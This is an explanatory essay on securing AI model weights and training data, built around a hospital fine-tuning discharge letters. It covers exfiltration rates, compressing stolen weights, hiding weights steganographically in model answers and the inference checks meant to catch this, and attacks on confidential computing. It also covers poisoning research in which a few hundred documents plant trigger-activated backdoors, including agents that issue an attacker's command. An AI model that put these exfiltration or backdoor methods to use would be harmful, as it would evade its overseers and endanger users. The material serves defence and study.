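The time needed to copy out the weights is their size divided by the outgoing rate. At 1 megabyte per second, a terabyte takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 10 kilobytes per second, it takes 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years. RAND suggests a still lower limit at SL4, perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year across all connections, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second for a terabyte of weights.

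Thieves can compress a model's weights before copying them out. Companies already run models at a quarter of their original size with little loss in performance. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model so heavily that it worked badly, then briefly retrained it to repair the damage. The retraining would be too much trouble for everyday use, but it is acceptable to a thief.

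| Outgoing rate | Full terabyte | Compressed 4 times | Compressed 14 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days | 20 hours |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 9.5 months | 12 weeks |
| 5% of the weights per year | 20 years | 5 years | 17 months |

The last column comes from a small model with 1.5 billion weights. Brown and colleagues cut each weight from 16 bits to 1.15, making it about 14 times smaller, although they report 16 times. After retraining, the model scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, down from 56.5%.

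A model with 7 billion weights did much worse, with its score dropping from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, though it also had only a twentieth as much retraining. Brown and colleagues suggest that large models may compress 100 times or more, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals, and didn't test whether the model still worked. A defender should plan for at least the 4-times column and treat the 14-times column as a serious possibility.

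Limiting how fast each server can send data out is not enough to protect the weights if an attacker controls many servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the model from each. For a one-terabyte model, each piece is 100 megabytes, so the theft takes less than three hours even if every server is limited to 10 kilobytes per second. The limit therefore has to apply to the total data leaving all the servers.

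One of RAND's examples for SL3 is weak against an intruder who controls many accounts. It limits each approved researcher to 1 gigabyte of output a month, so a thief with one account would need 1,000 months to take a terabyte. But RAND suggests up to 50 such accounts, and an intruder who controlled them all would need 20 months, or 5 months for a copy a quarter of the size.

Strict limits on outgoing data are hardest for companies that sell access to their models. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a provider that sends its customers 1,000 gigabytes a day. For a terabyte model, one day of that traffic is 20 times what RAND's 5% limit would allow in a year. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful, while others said they don't work and would severely harm legitimate use.

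The hospital has an easier job because its server sends so little data. If the wards receive 1,000 letters a day at 5 kilobytes each, the server needs to send only 5 megabytes a day. With a limit of 20 megabytes a day, stealing a 16-gigabyte model file would take 800 days, or about eight weeks if the file were compressed 14-fold. Backups and software updates would need their own controlled route, because otherwise somebody would soon raise the limit to make room for them.

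### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An attacker who controls a provider's server could steal the weights without an unusual connection by hiding pieces of them in the server's answers to customers. For instance, the server could choose between two equally natural words to signal a 0 or a 1. This is called *steganography*. The attacker can then collect the pieces by opening accounts as a customer.

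Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days such a theft would take:

*T* = *M* × *c* / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

The theft takes *Mc*/(*ENs*) days, where *M* is the model's size in bits, *c* is the fraction left after compression, *E* is the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts, and *s* is the share of the received bits that can carry hidden data. In the paper's example, the model is 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, and 200,000 accounts each receive 240,000 bits of text a day, a tenth of which can carry hidden data. The theft then takes 6,000 days without compression. Compressing the file to 1/32 of its size reduces this to about 188 days.

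They also assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. The thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is then about 0.2% (0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰) without compression and about 83% (0.999¹⁸⁸) with it. If each account also receives one image a day, the compressed theft takes under four days.

These figures are close to a worst case. They assume 32-fold compression, which is more than Brown and colleagues achieved without a clear loss of quality, and 200,000 accounts, which is the most they think could escape notice. With the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in its distillation case, the text-only theft would take more than four years. The fixed chance of detection is also unrealistic, since a busier attacker should be easier to notice.

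Rinberg and colleagues propose checking a model's answers for hidden data. The model picks each word partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the provider records the seed, a separate server can repeat the calculation and find which word an uncompromised server would have chosen. Checking a finished answer takes less computing than writing it. Rounding causes slight differences even between uncompromised servers, so an attacker can still hide a little data in those differences.

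On a model with 30 billion weights, this check left the attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity. Stealing a terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Compressing the file 14 times would cut that to roughly two weeks, so a provider would still need people to watch for alerts. The check also fails if the attacker controls the checking server.

*Haiku to Opus* suggests using compression to defend against weight theft, because text compresses much better than weights do. A provider can compress its answers before sending them and lower the limit on outgoing data to match. In a stricter version, the strongest model sits behind the limit and gives very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply. Users would get some, but probably not all, of the stronger model's ability.

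Brown and colleagues also tried to make the weights harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression helped by only 3–10%. Constantly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together, failed against an attacker who knew how to put them back in a standard order. Hiding a watermark in the weights worked better. The watermark records where and when a copy was in use and takes a tenth of a second to add, and it survived further training. It can't recover a stolen file, and nobody has tested this version against a thief who tries to remove it.

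### Encrypting weights while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage, but a server has to decrypt them to answer a question. An administrator or intruder with full control of that server could then copy them from memory. Confidential computing closes this gap by running the model in hardware-protected memory. A typical design works as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the weights before sending them to the server.
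2. The server sets up a protected area of memory and produces attestation, the signed evidence of its hardware and software.
3. The owner's key service compares that evidence with a list of approved versions.
4. If they match, the service sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can read.
5. The approved program decrypts the weights there and sends out only the model's answers.

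An administrator can still copy the encrypted file but can't use it. RAND's version is stricter, because the hardware creates the key itself and never releases it. RAND also requires somebody to audit and sign the program in step 5, because if that program has a function for exporting weights, the hardware won't block the export.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next big step for protecting weights. In mid-2024, however, the versions for AI chips were not ready for everyday use and offered no protection against someone with physical access to the machine.

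Researchers have since shown that physical access is a real weakness. In October 2025, a team from several US institutions published TEE.fail, an attack on protected memory in Intel and AMD processors. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept data travelling between the processor and its memory chips. The processors encrypt this data, but the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted output. The team used these repeated patterns to recover secret keys, including keys that sign attestations.

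Someone with a signing key can fake the evidence in step 2, and the owner's key service will then send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. The team showed that this could also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies partly on the main processor. Two related attacks from the same autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked against an older type of memory. The equipment for Battering RAM cost about $50.

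Chip makers generally do not claim that their confidential computing products stop physical attacks. The technology is therefore most useful against remote intruders and a cloud company's ordinary administrators. The data centre still needs to prevent technicians from tampering with the hardware, using locked racks, guards and a rule that nobody works on the machines alone.

### Protecting the ideas behind a model

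A competitor who can't steal a model's weights may try to steal the methods that produced them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's framework to these methods in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They report that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Stealing a year's worth of ideas could therefore help a competitor as much as nearly tripling its computing power.

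Limits on outgoing data hardly protect important ideas, because such an idea may fit in a sentence. Engineers carry these ideas in their heads to conferences and new jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways for an attacker to obtain them, including reading over someone's shoulder on a train. The people they consulted worried most about human contact, particularly employees who accidentally reveal something in conversation.

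Their main remedy is to divide the research so that few people know all of it. At the second of their five levels, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. The third adds formal groups with membership lists, and the fourth separates the groups' data with encryption. At the fifth, nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups, and researchers face travel restrictions and may live on site.

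AI tools can undo this separation. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's secret method when answering another team's question. The assistant should have the same access as the person asking.

Strict separation also hinders research more than restricting access to weights does, since a researcher can often work without the weights file but needs to talk to colleagues. AI research frequently involves combining ideas from different areas, which strict separation prevents. The two lower levels impose little burden and are sensible for most companies. The highest would make sense for only a few secrets, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which ones.

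### What the large companies say they do

Anthropic gave the most specific account in May 2025, when it tightened security for its strongest models. It described more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, a rule that staff computers may run only approved programs, and "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. The controls mainly targeted sophisticated non-state attackers, which roughly corresponds to SL3. The value of the limits on outgoing data depends on the rate they allow, as the difference between 12 days and three years shows.

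In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and distinguished what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). It cited RAND's view of state attackers and said a single company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements. Anthropic's separate roadmap still lists preventing the theft and sabotage of its models as a goal.

OpenAI said in June 2024 that several people had to approve access to the weights stored on its research computers, and that the network blocked outgoing connections except to listed addresses. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI also said that outsiders use its most capable models through an API so that the weights "remain controlled". API access protects the weights from customers but not from staff or intruders.

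Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, uses RAND's security levels directly. It recommends about SL2 for models with certain dangerous abilities and about SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

Customers and governments can't easily compare these accounts, because one lists controls, another describes a network from two years ago, and the third sets targets. A useful disclosure would include how many people can copy the weights, the total limit on outgoing data, and the result of an outside team's attempt to steal a model. Companies may reasonably keep some details from attackers, but they could show those details to an independent assessor.

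### Can a company keep out a state?

In 2024 RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is meant to make the highest security level, SL5, achievable by 2028 or 2029. It has 43 controls in ten families and builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls for US government systems. This first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff, because a company can't shield a data centre or vet a workforce in a few weeks. The task force wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

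*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that more than 50 people from AI companies, chip suppliers, national security and elsewhere are involved in the taskforce. The group is building mock data centres with AI companies, according to a team member's profile at the research programme MATS. Its standard is still at version 0.1, so it is better evidence of what a company should start building than of which defences will stop an attack by a state.

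RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic than the 2024 report. It describes data centres that could protect models from advanced state attackers using strict separation and one-way data links, and says that organisations can build them now with proven technology. The two reports are fairly easy to reconcile, because the new data centres would only run finished models, and RAND recommends them for national security and emergencies. An AI company also has to train models, let researchers experiment and serve the public, all of which need more connections.

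In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a US national effort to reach SL5. Government help would make sense, since intelligence agencies know more about state attackers than companies do. But it would also give the government more influence over private companies and their models, which customers in other countries might not welcome.

Doubts about SL5 don't weaken the case for SL3 or SL4. If a theft needs a $10 million operation instead of a $10,000 one, far fewer people can attempt it. Delay also helps, because a model that takes three years to steal will be out of date by then. But if the model can help someone make a weapon, it will help just as much three years later.

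*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) argues that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. Guarding weights probably has the same limit, since other developers may eventually build an equally capable model. Society would have to use the extra time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software.

### Research, insiders and open weights

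Strict access controls slow research, including some safety research. People who study a model's inner workings often need to read its weights, and their usual tools don't meet RAND's SL3 rules. RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Companies can reduce the conflict between security and research by letting researchers develop their tools on small models, then run the finished tools on the large one inside a restricted server. Early, exploratory work on the largest models will still take longer.

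Insiders are a problem at every level. RAND's experts gave a crime group, or an intelligence agency running a standard operation, a 60–80% chance of making progress through bribery at a company with only basic security. They put the strongest states above 80%. Requiring approval from two people helps because an attacker must then recruit or deceive a second person. In a US Defense Department study that RAND cites, people had seen worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of employee theft cases that ended in conviction. This justifies giving staff an easy way to report concerns, though it also suggests that many thefts come without warning.

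Supporters of open weights question whether companies should keep model weights private at all. When a developer publishes its weights, a hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient notes to an outside company. Researchers can examine the model freely, and no provider can withdraw it. Providers also can't block legitimate uses, which is why Hugging Face turned to an open model during the July attack.

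These arguments are strong for models that add little to what an attacker could already do. They are weaker for a model unusually good at hacking or biology, because its developer can't withdraw the weights once they are published, even if the risk turns out to be worse than expected. RAND excludes published models from its framework, since guarding one copy of a public file is pointless, and says the decision to publish should depend on the risk.

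Both positions can be right for the hospital. If it downloaded its starting model from a public site, nobody gains much by stealing that file. But the version it fine-tuned on discharge letters needs the same protection as the letters, even if it differs from the public model by less than 1%.

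## Who should be able to read or change training data?

The hospital keeps its letters in a training folder, and more people and programs need access to that folder than to the model's weights. Anyone who can read the folder can leak a patient's diagnosis, or medical text that the hospital licensed from a publisher and may not share. Write access also lets a person or program change how the model behaves.

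Write access to the letters deserves stricter control than read access, even though a leak is serious and can't be undone. A leak exposes only the patients whose letters are copied, while a few hundred altered letters might affect every patient whose discharge letter the model later drafts. The hospital might never find out why follow-ups were going missing. Write access is also easier to restrict, because far fewer people need to change the letters than to read them.

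### How few documents it takes

Researchers used to measure poisoning by the share of the training data an attacker controlled, often assuming 0.1%. Large models therefore looked safer, since 0.1% of an enormous dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

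The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The amount of text grew with the size of the model, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

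The researchers detected gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

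The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to the hospital's case. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the attack worked.

The experiment was limited to gibberish, which is a simple behaviour to teach, and to models with no more than 13 billion weights. The researchers also didn't give their newly trained models the further training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related test, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

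Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, filled part of that gap. They poisoned the web text used to train models of up to 4 billion weights, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, and the backdoor survived. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% of prompts with another.

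However, that 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the less effective trigger, the attack's success rate dropped to 1.4% of prompts in a single run. Reliably making an agent take a harmful action after clean training therefore seems to require far more than 250 documents.

Adding clean data does not reliably remove unwanted behaviour from a model, and can strengthen it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 600 requests from a user named Michael, answered with bird names that have gone out of use since 1838. Afterwards, the model answered Michael's general questions like a person from the 19th century 8.1% of the time. When they added 20,000 examples with other users and current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%. They suggest that the contrast taught the model to connect the old-fashioned style with Michael.

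This weakens one piece of advice in *AI Data Security*, the May 2025 guidance from US and allied agencies, which is to add clean examples until they outnumber the poisoned ones. It also means a batch of data can look harmless when engineers test it alone but create a backdoor once they mix it with the rest.

Anthropic points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any data into the training set, not producing enough of it. The hospital should therefore pay most attention to who can add letters, and shouldn't trust a contribution just because it is small. A labeller who marks 60 letters a day would get through 250 in just over four days. Nobody knows how many bad labels would make this model omit follow-ups, but the hospital shouldn't assume the number is large.

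### Setting up access to the letters

The hospital can start by sorting its data by sensitivity. Letters with names need the strictest limits on who can read them. Masked letters, in which software has replaced names and addresses with realistic false ones, need somewhat looser limits, though an unusual illness may still identify a patient. Invented letters and published medical text need few limits on who can read them, but the limits on who can change them need to be as strict as for the real letters, because the model learns from all of them.

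The agencies advise treating an AI system's output as at least as sensitive as the data that went into it. For the hospital, this includes the model's drafts, since a model can reveal some of its training data to users.

Next, the hospital grants access for a stated purpose and a limited time. A data engineer who is correcting dates in cardiology letters doesn't need the psychiatric letters, and no longer needs the cardiology letters once the corrections are done. The table shows one possible arrangement, which adds a data steward who approves changes but can't propose them.

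| Principal | May read | May change | Access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly copy job | New letters | Add them to a waiting area | After each run |
| Outside labeller | One batch of masked letters | Propose labels for that batch | When the batch is finished |
| Data engineer | Letters needed for one project | Propose corrections | After four weeks, unless renewed |
| Data steward | Proposed changes and the letters they affect | Accept or reject changes | When the steward leaves the role |
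| Training job | One approved version of the dataset | Nothing | When the run ends |
| Testing job | The test set | Nothing | When the test ends |

Proposed changes stay in the waiting area until the steward accepts them, so the copy job and the labellers can add any number of them without affecting the model.

The steward can't read everything, but random checks help. If an attacker has altered 250 of 200,000 letters and the steward reads a random 1%, the chance of missing every altered letter is about 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8%. This helps only if the steward can recognise an altered letter, and a missing follow-up looks like an honest mistake. It is therefore better for the steward to have a second labeller mark the sampled letters independently, then look for anyone whose labels often differ from the second labeller's. Given Clarke and colleagues' result, engineers should examine each new batch and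 also test a model trained on the whole mixture before release.

Once the steward accepts a set of changes, the system saves a snapshot, a fixed version of the dataset with a hash of every letter. The agencies recommend that whoever revises the data sign the revision, as a developer signs a model file, and that each revision be added as a new entry rather than replace the old one. Before a training run, the system checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies advise abandoning the run and auditing the whole database.

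Keeping every version conflicts with deleting a patient's letter when the law or the patient requires it. The agencies accept that old material sometimes has to be deleted. The hospital could encrypt each letter with a separate key and destroy that key when it has to delete the letter. The hash would remain as evidence that the letter existed, but nobody could exactly rebuild a snapshot that included it.

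A provenance record shows where each item came from and what happened to it. For a letter, the record might list the ward it came from, the time it was copied, the version of the masking software used, the labeller and the steward. The agencies want this record kept in a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit, so that no single person can secretly rewrite it.

Suppose the hospital learns in June that someone stole a labeller's login in March. With the ledger, engineers can list every label from that account and the snapshots that include those labels, then use the signed record of each training run to find the affected models. They can return to an earlier model and retrain without the suspect labels. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker must choose the poisoned samples first and the defender can inspect the data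 and the model afterwards, an advantage the hospital has only if it kept the data.

Finally, the system should log reads as well as changes. Copying a letter doesn't alter it, so hashes and snapshots can't reveal a leak. If labellers normally open 60 letters a day and one account opens 600, someone should phone the account's owner that afternoon.

### Outside labellers and the test set

Companies that supply training data handle confidential material from many clients. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found anyone with the link could open 85 documents belonging to the data-labelling company Scale AI. The documents included training data and instructions for labellers, and some were editable.

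The editable instructions may have been the more dangerous files. Someone who changes them can change thousands of labels without touching the dataset, because honest labellers will follow the new rule. If someone changed the hospital's instructions so that routine blood tests no longer counted as follow-ups, its model would learn to leave them out. Instructions therefore need the same approval and version history as the letters.

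A labelling company can also be breached through its own suppliers. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source project. Meta then paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). A pause limits further exposure but can't recover any data the attackers already have.

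The hospital can reduce this risk by keeping the letters on its own servers instead of sending them to the labelling company. Labellers would log in to a page on those servers, see one masked letter at a time and mark the follow-up. The page would have no download button, and labellers' accounts could not access the letter store directly. A labeller could still photograph the screen, but copying thousands of letters that way would be slow and would show up in the read log. Souly and colleagues mention that attackers might poison fine-tuning data by infiltrating contractors, though they note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of planting text on the web.

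The test set needs its own restrictions. Engineers keep its letters out of training so that they can measure how well the model handles new ones. If a letter is in both the training and test sets, the model may score well on it because it has memorized it. The agencies call for separate training, development and evaluation data. The hospital should divide its letters by patient, since two letters about the same patient often share whole paragraphs.

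Labellers who work on the training letters shouldn't be able to see or edit the test set. An attacker who could write to both might poison the model and then change the test answers to match. Changes to the test set should be rare, and a different pair of people should approve them.

Even a well-guarded test set is unlikely to expose a backdoor, because its letters probably don't contain the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the clean ones on general tests. The agencies suggest that sudden changes in a model's performance point to an attack and gradual ones to ordinary changes in the data. That may help detect crude poisoning, but a well-made backdoor causes no visible change until someone uses it.

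### Microsoft's 38-terabyte leak

In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers posted a link on GitHub for downloading image-recognition models. The files were in a private storage account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the link included a token that gave access to them. Whoever creates this kind of token chooses which files it covers, what its holder may do and when it expires.

Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the token covered the whole storage account, which contained 38 terabytes of private data as well as the public files. The private data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The token was due to expire on 5 October 2021, but on 6 October somebody extended it to 2051.

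It also let its holder overwrite and delete files. The models were in a format that can run code when someone loads them, so an attacker could have replaced them and infected the computers of researchers who trusted Microsoft's page.

Wiz, a cloud security company, reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked the token two days later. The token had been public for almost three years. Azure kept no list of such tokens, so the account would still have looked private to an administrator. Microsoft (2023) said the link exposed no customer data. It also disclosed that its own scanner had found the link earlier, but the finding had been wrongly dismissed as a false positive.

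Putting the public files in a separate storage account would have prevented the leak, because the token, even with the same careless settings, would have given access only to files meant for everyone. Preventing tampering would also have required making the token read-only. Microsoft's general advice to let such links expire within an hour is sensible for sharing between colleagues but impractical for a public download page. The expiry date also did little here because someone could renew the token for 30 years, apparently without anyone questioning its scope.

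The hospital should likewise never share a link into its main letter store. If a university wants the invented letters for a study, an engineer can copy them to a separate store and give the university read-only access. The hospital also has to turn on access logs in advance. Azure required customers to turn them on for each storage account and charged extra for them, so an owner who hadn't paid for logs might be unable to find out who had used a leaked link.

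### Data from the open web

These controls depend on the hospital deciding who can write to its data, but nobody decides that for the web text used to train its starting model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in training data. The researchers used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, and simulated the comments to avoid harming real sites.

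Researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of web pages. The software that extracts text from a page kept the comment in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the usual quality filters. An attacker's comment would therefore reach the final dataset from about 0.13% of pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055). To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, the attacker would have to target roughly 190,000. They could do this with automated commenting, although the estimate assumes they can post in every comment section, and some sites require an account or review comments first.

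Graf and colleagues also trained models on such comments, which shifted the models' preferences between pairs of competing companies. After fine-tuning on clean data, the larger models kept less of the bias than the smaller ones. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that among their agents, larger models were more vulnerable. The two teams planted very different behaviours in fairly small models, so neither result settles what would happen in a leading model.

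Some opponents of AI already run services that feed deliberately false text and faulty code to the programs that collect training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found 564 documents from three such sites in Common Crawl, and one page in FineWeb, a widely used training dataset. They also tested code from one of the services. Two-thirds of the samples contained errors such as broken logic, yet 93.6% passed a public filter for training data, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filter mostly checked the code's format rather than its correctness.

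The agencies suggest that publishers of datasets made up of web addresses include a hash of the content at each address, so that developers can discard anything that has changed. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages on a known schedule, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, leaving little time for anyone to correct it. The agencies cite an estimate that this could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. To make this harder, they suggest copying pages in a random order or holding back new edits until someone has reviewed them.

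Pages gathered from the web at large have no trusted original to compare with. The agencies suggest relying on material that appears on many different websites. That would stop someone who controls a single site, but an attacker who posts the same comment on thousands of sites might get past this check. The agencies advise organisations not to use web-crawled data if they can't check it properly.

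The hospital can follow that advice for its own fine-tuning, but it can't retrain its starting model without web text. It can ask the supplier to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material, but that wouldn't cover poison nobody has found. Hu and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's actions before they run is more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. The program in front of the hospital's booking system already checks actions this way.

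## Can a model respect the access rules of the data it uses?

Checking an agent's actions can stop a harmful booking, but it won't stop a model from revealing the contents of letters it was trained on. Suppose a cardiologist may open only letters about their own patients. The letter store applies that rule every time, but training turns all 200,000 letters into one set of weights with no record of who may read what. Anyone who can question the model may be able to get details from letters they aren't allowed to open. Later withdrawing someone's access to a letter, or deleting the letter, doesn't change the weights.

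### How much models remember

Models can repeat long passages almost word for word. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models from 2025. When simply asked, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Most of the team's attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. A famous book probably appears many times in training data and a discharge letter only once, so these figures are weak evidence about the hospital's risk.

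Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, studied a case much closer to the hospital's. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health, then prompted it with text from those records. Its 10,000 responses repeated 3,192 protected details: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 places.

Li and colleagues left the identifying details in the records to measure the risk. Masking those details first would help, but perhaps not enough. When the researchers read 200 responses that overlapped with the records, they found 30 protected details that their detection software had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive items, such as substance use and family circumstances, which masking software doesn't usually look for.

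A model can repeat text it hasn't memorised. Clinical notes contain many stock phrases, and a model can also guess an age or copy a date from its prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that researchers must therefore also test comparable text the model never trained on. In the Yale study, the fine-tuned model repeated a run of 30 tokens 28% of the time when given a 500-token prompt, compared with 7% before it was fine-tuned on the records, so most of the repetition came from the fine-tuning.

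### Looking records up under the user's own permissions

The most dependable remedy is to keep restricted records out of training and look them up when someone asks. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a system searches a store of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's prompt. The hospital could fine-tune its model on invented letters, to teach it the format, and then work like this:

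1. An indexing program splits each new letter into passages and labels every passage with the patient number and department.
2. It converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a search can find passages on the same subject.
3. A clinician logs in and asks a question. The search service looks up which patients this clinician is treating today.
4. The service searches only those patients' passages and picks the closest matches.
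5. It confirms each match with the letter store, then adds the passages to the prompt.
6. The model writes an answer, and the log records which passages it received.

The clinician's identity in step 3 has to come from the login service, because a user can type any name into a prompt. The search service also has to apply the clinician's permissions instead of its own, or it becomes a confused deputy with access to every letter.

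Some systems search everything and remove the forbidden passages afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this method the easiest to build but the weakest, because the store has already released the forbidden passages and one faulty filter can let them through to the model. Filtering late can also make the answers worse. If the search returns the ten closest passages and the user is allowed to read only one of them, the model has to answer from that one, even if twenty permitted passages rank slightly lower.

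The safer design in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* filters before the search, checks again afterwards, and keeps the most sensitive documents in a separate store. The hospital might keep psychiatric letters in such a store. Giving every group its own store would be harder to manage, since a letter that three groups may read would need three copies.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting these systems, also favours early checks. It cites a test of 1,000 queries in which rules inside the database reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero. That is a difference of only two queries, so the better argument for early checks is that a passage the database never releases can't leak at a later step.

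Using another AI model as the filter is less reliable than using a database rule, which doesn't depend on interpreting what a sentence means. *ARBITER* (2025) tested models as role-based filters, and the best model at checking finished answers was right 82% of the time. Checking both questions and answers worked better.

### Stale permissions and shared caches

The labels on the passages can go out of date. If each label lists the staff who may read the passage, the hospital could have to update thousands of labels when a cardiologist changes wards, and the cardiologist will keep the old access wherever an update fails. The design above avoids most of this by labelling passages with the patient number, which rarely changes, and looking up the treating staff for each question. The check in step 5 catches letters that the hospital has restricted or deleted since the last indexing run.

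A cache can bypass all these checks. To save computing time, a system may store the answer to a common question and reuse it. If a cardiologist asks about patient 3307 and a billing clerk then asks the same question, the clerk might receive the cardiologist's answer without any search. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of healthcare systems, describes a similar risk in shared clinical assistants that retain context from an earlier conversation. The hospital should keep a separate cache for each user and clear it whenever that user's permissions change.

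A search that follows links between records needs to check permission at every link. A cardiology letter may refer to a genetic test, which may refer to a relative's file, and permission to read the letter doesn't cover that file. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that checks authorization at each step of such a search.

### Answers that reveal more together

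Even when every document has the correct permissions, users can combine answers they are allowed to see to learn something they aren't. Suppose billing clerks may see ward totals but not individual diagnoses. A clerk asks how many patients on the ward had alcohol withdrawal last week, and the answer is three. The clerk then asks how many of them were under 80, and the answer is two. If the clerk knows that patient 3307 was the only person on the ward aged 80 or older, the clerk can work out that this patient had alcohol withdrawal.

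Refusing to give totals below ten would block these two questions, but totals of 41 and 40 would reveal just as much. The hospital could instead offer a fixed set of monthly figures, or limit how finely a clerk can divide them. *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, a study of radiology reports, describes a related problem with records stripped of names. A medication name or device identifier could still help identify a patient if someone matches it with outside data.

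A model makes this kind of inference much easier, because it can combine fifty permitted passages in seconds and explain what they imply. *Protection Is Not One Event* points out that a perfect score for blocking unauthorised searches doesn't measure what authorised users can learn. The hospital therefore has to decide which conclusions a clerk may reach as well as which documents the clerk may read.

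### Separate model parts for separate groups

Sometimes an organisation wants to train a model on restricted data because the model learns more that way than by looking up a few passages. In the Yale study, fine-tuning raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 48.6% to 54.8%. To respect access rules, the organisation can train a separate part of the model for each group and switch on only the parts a user is entitled to.

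*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) uses *LoRA adapters* to make a model respect access rules. These are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The paper defines a *security domain* as a set of records that require the same credentials. Access control is correct if the model answers every user with only its original weights and the adapters for the domains that user may access.

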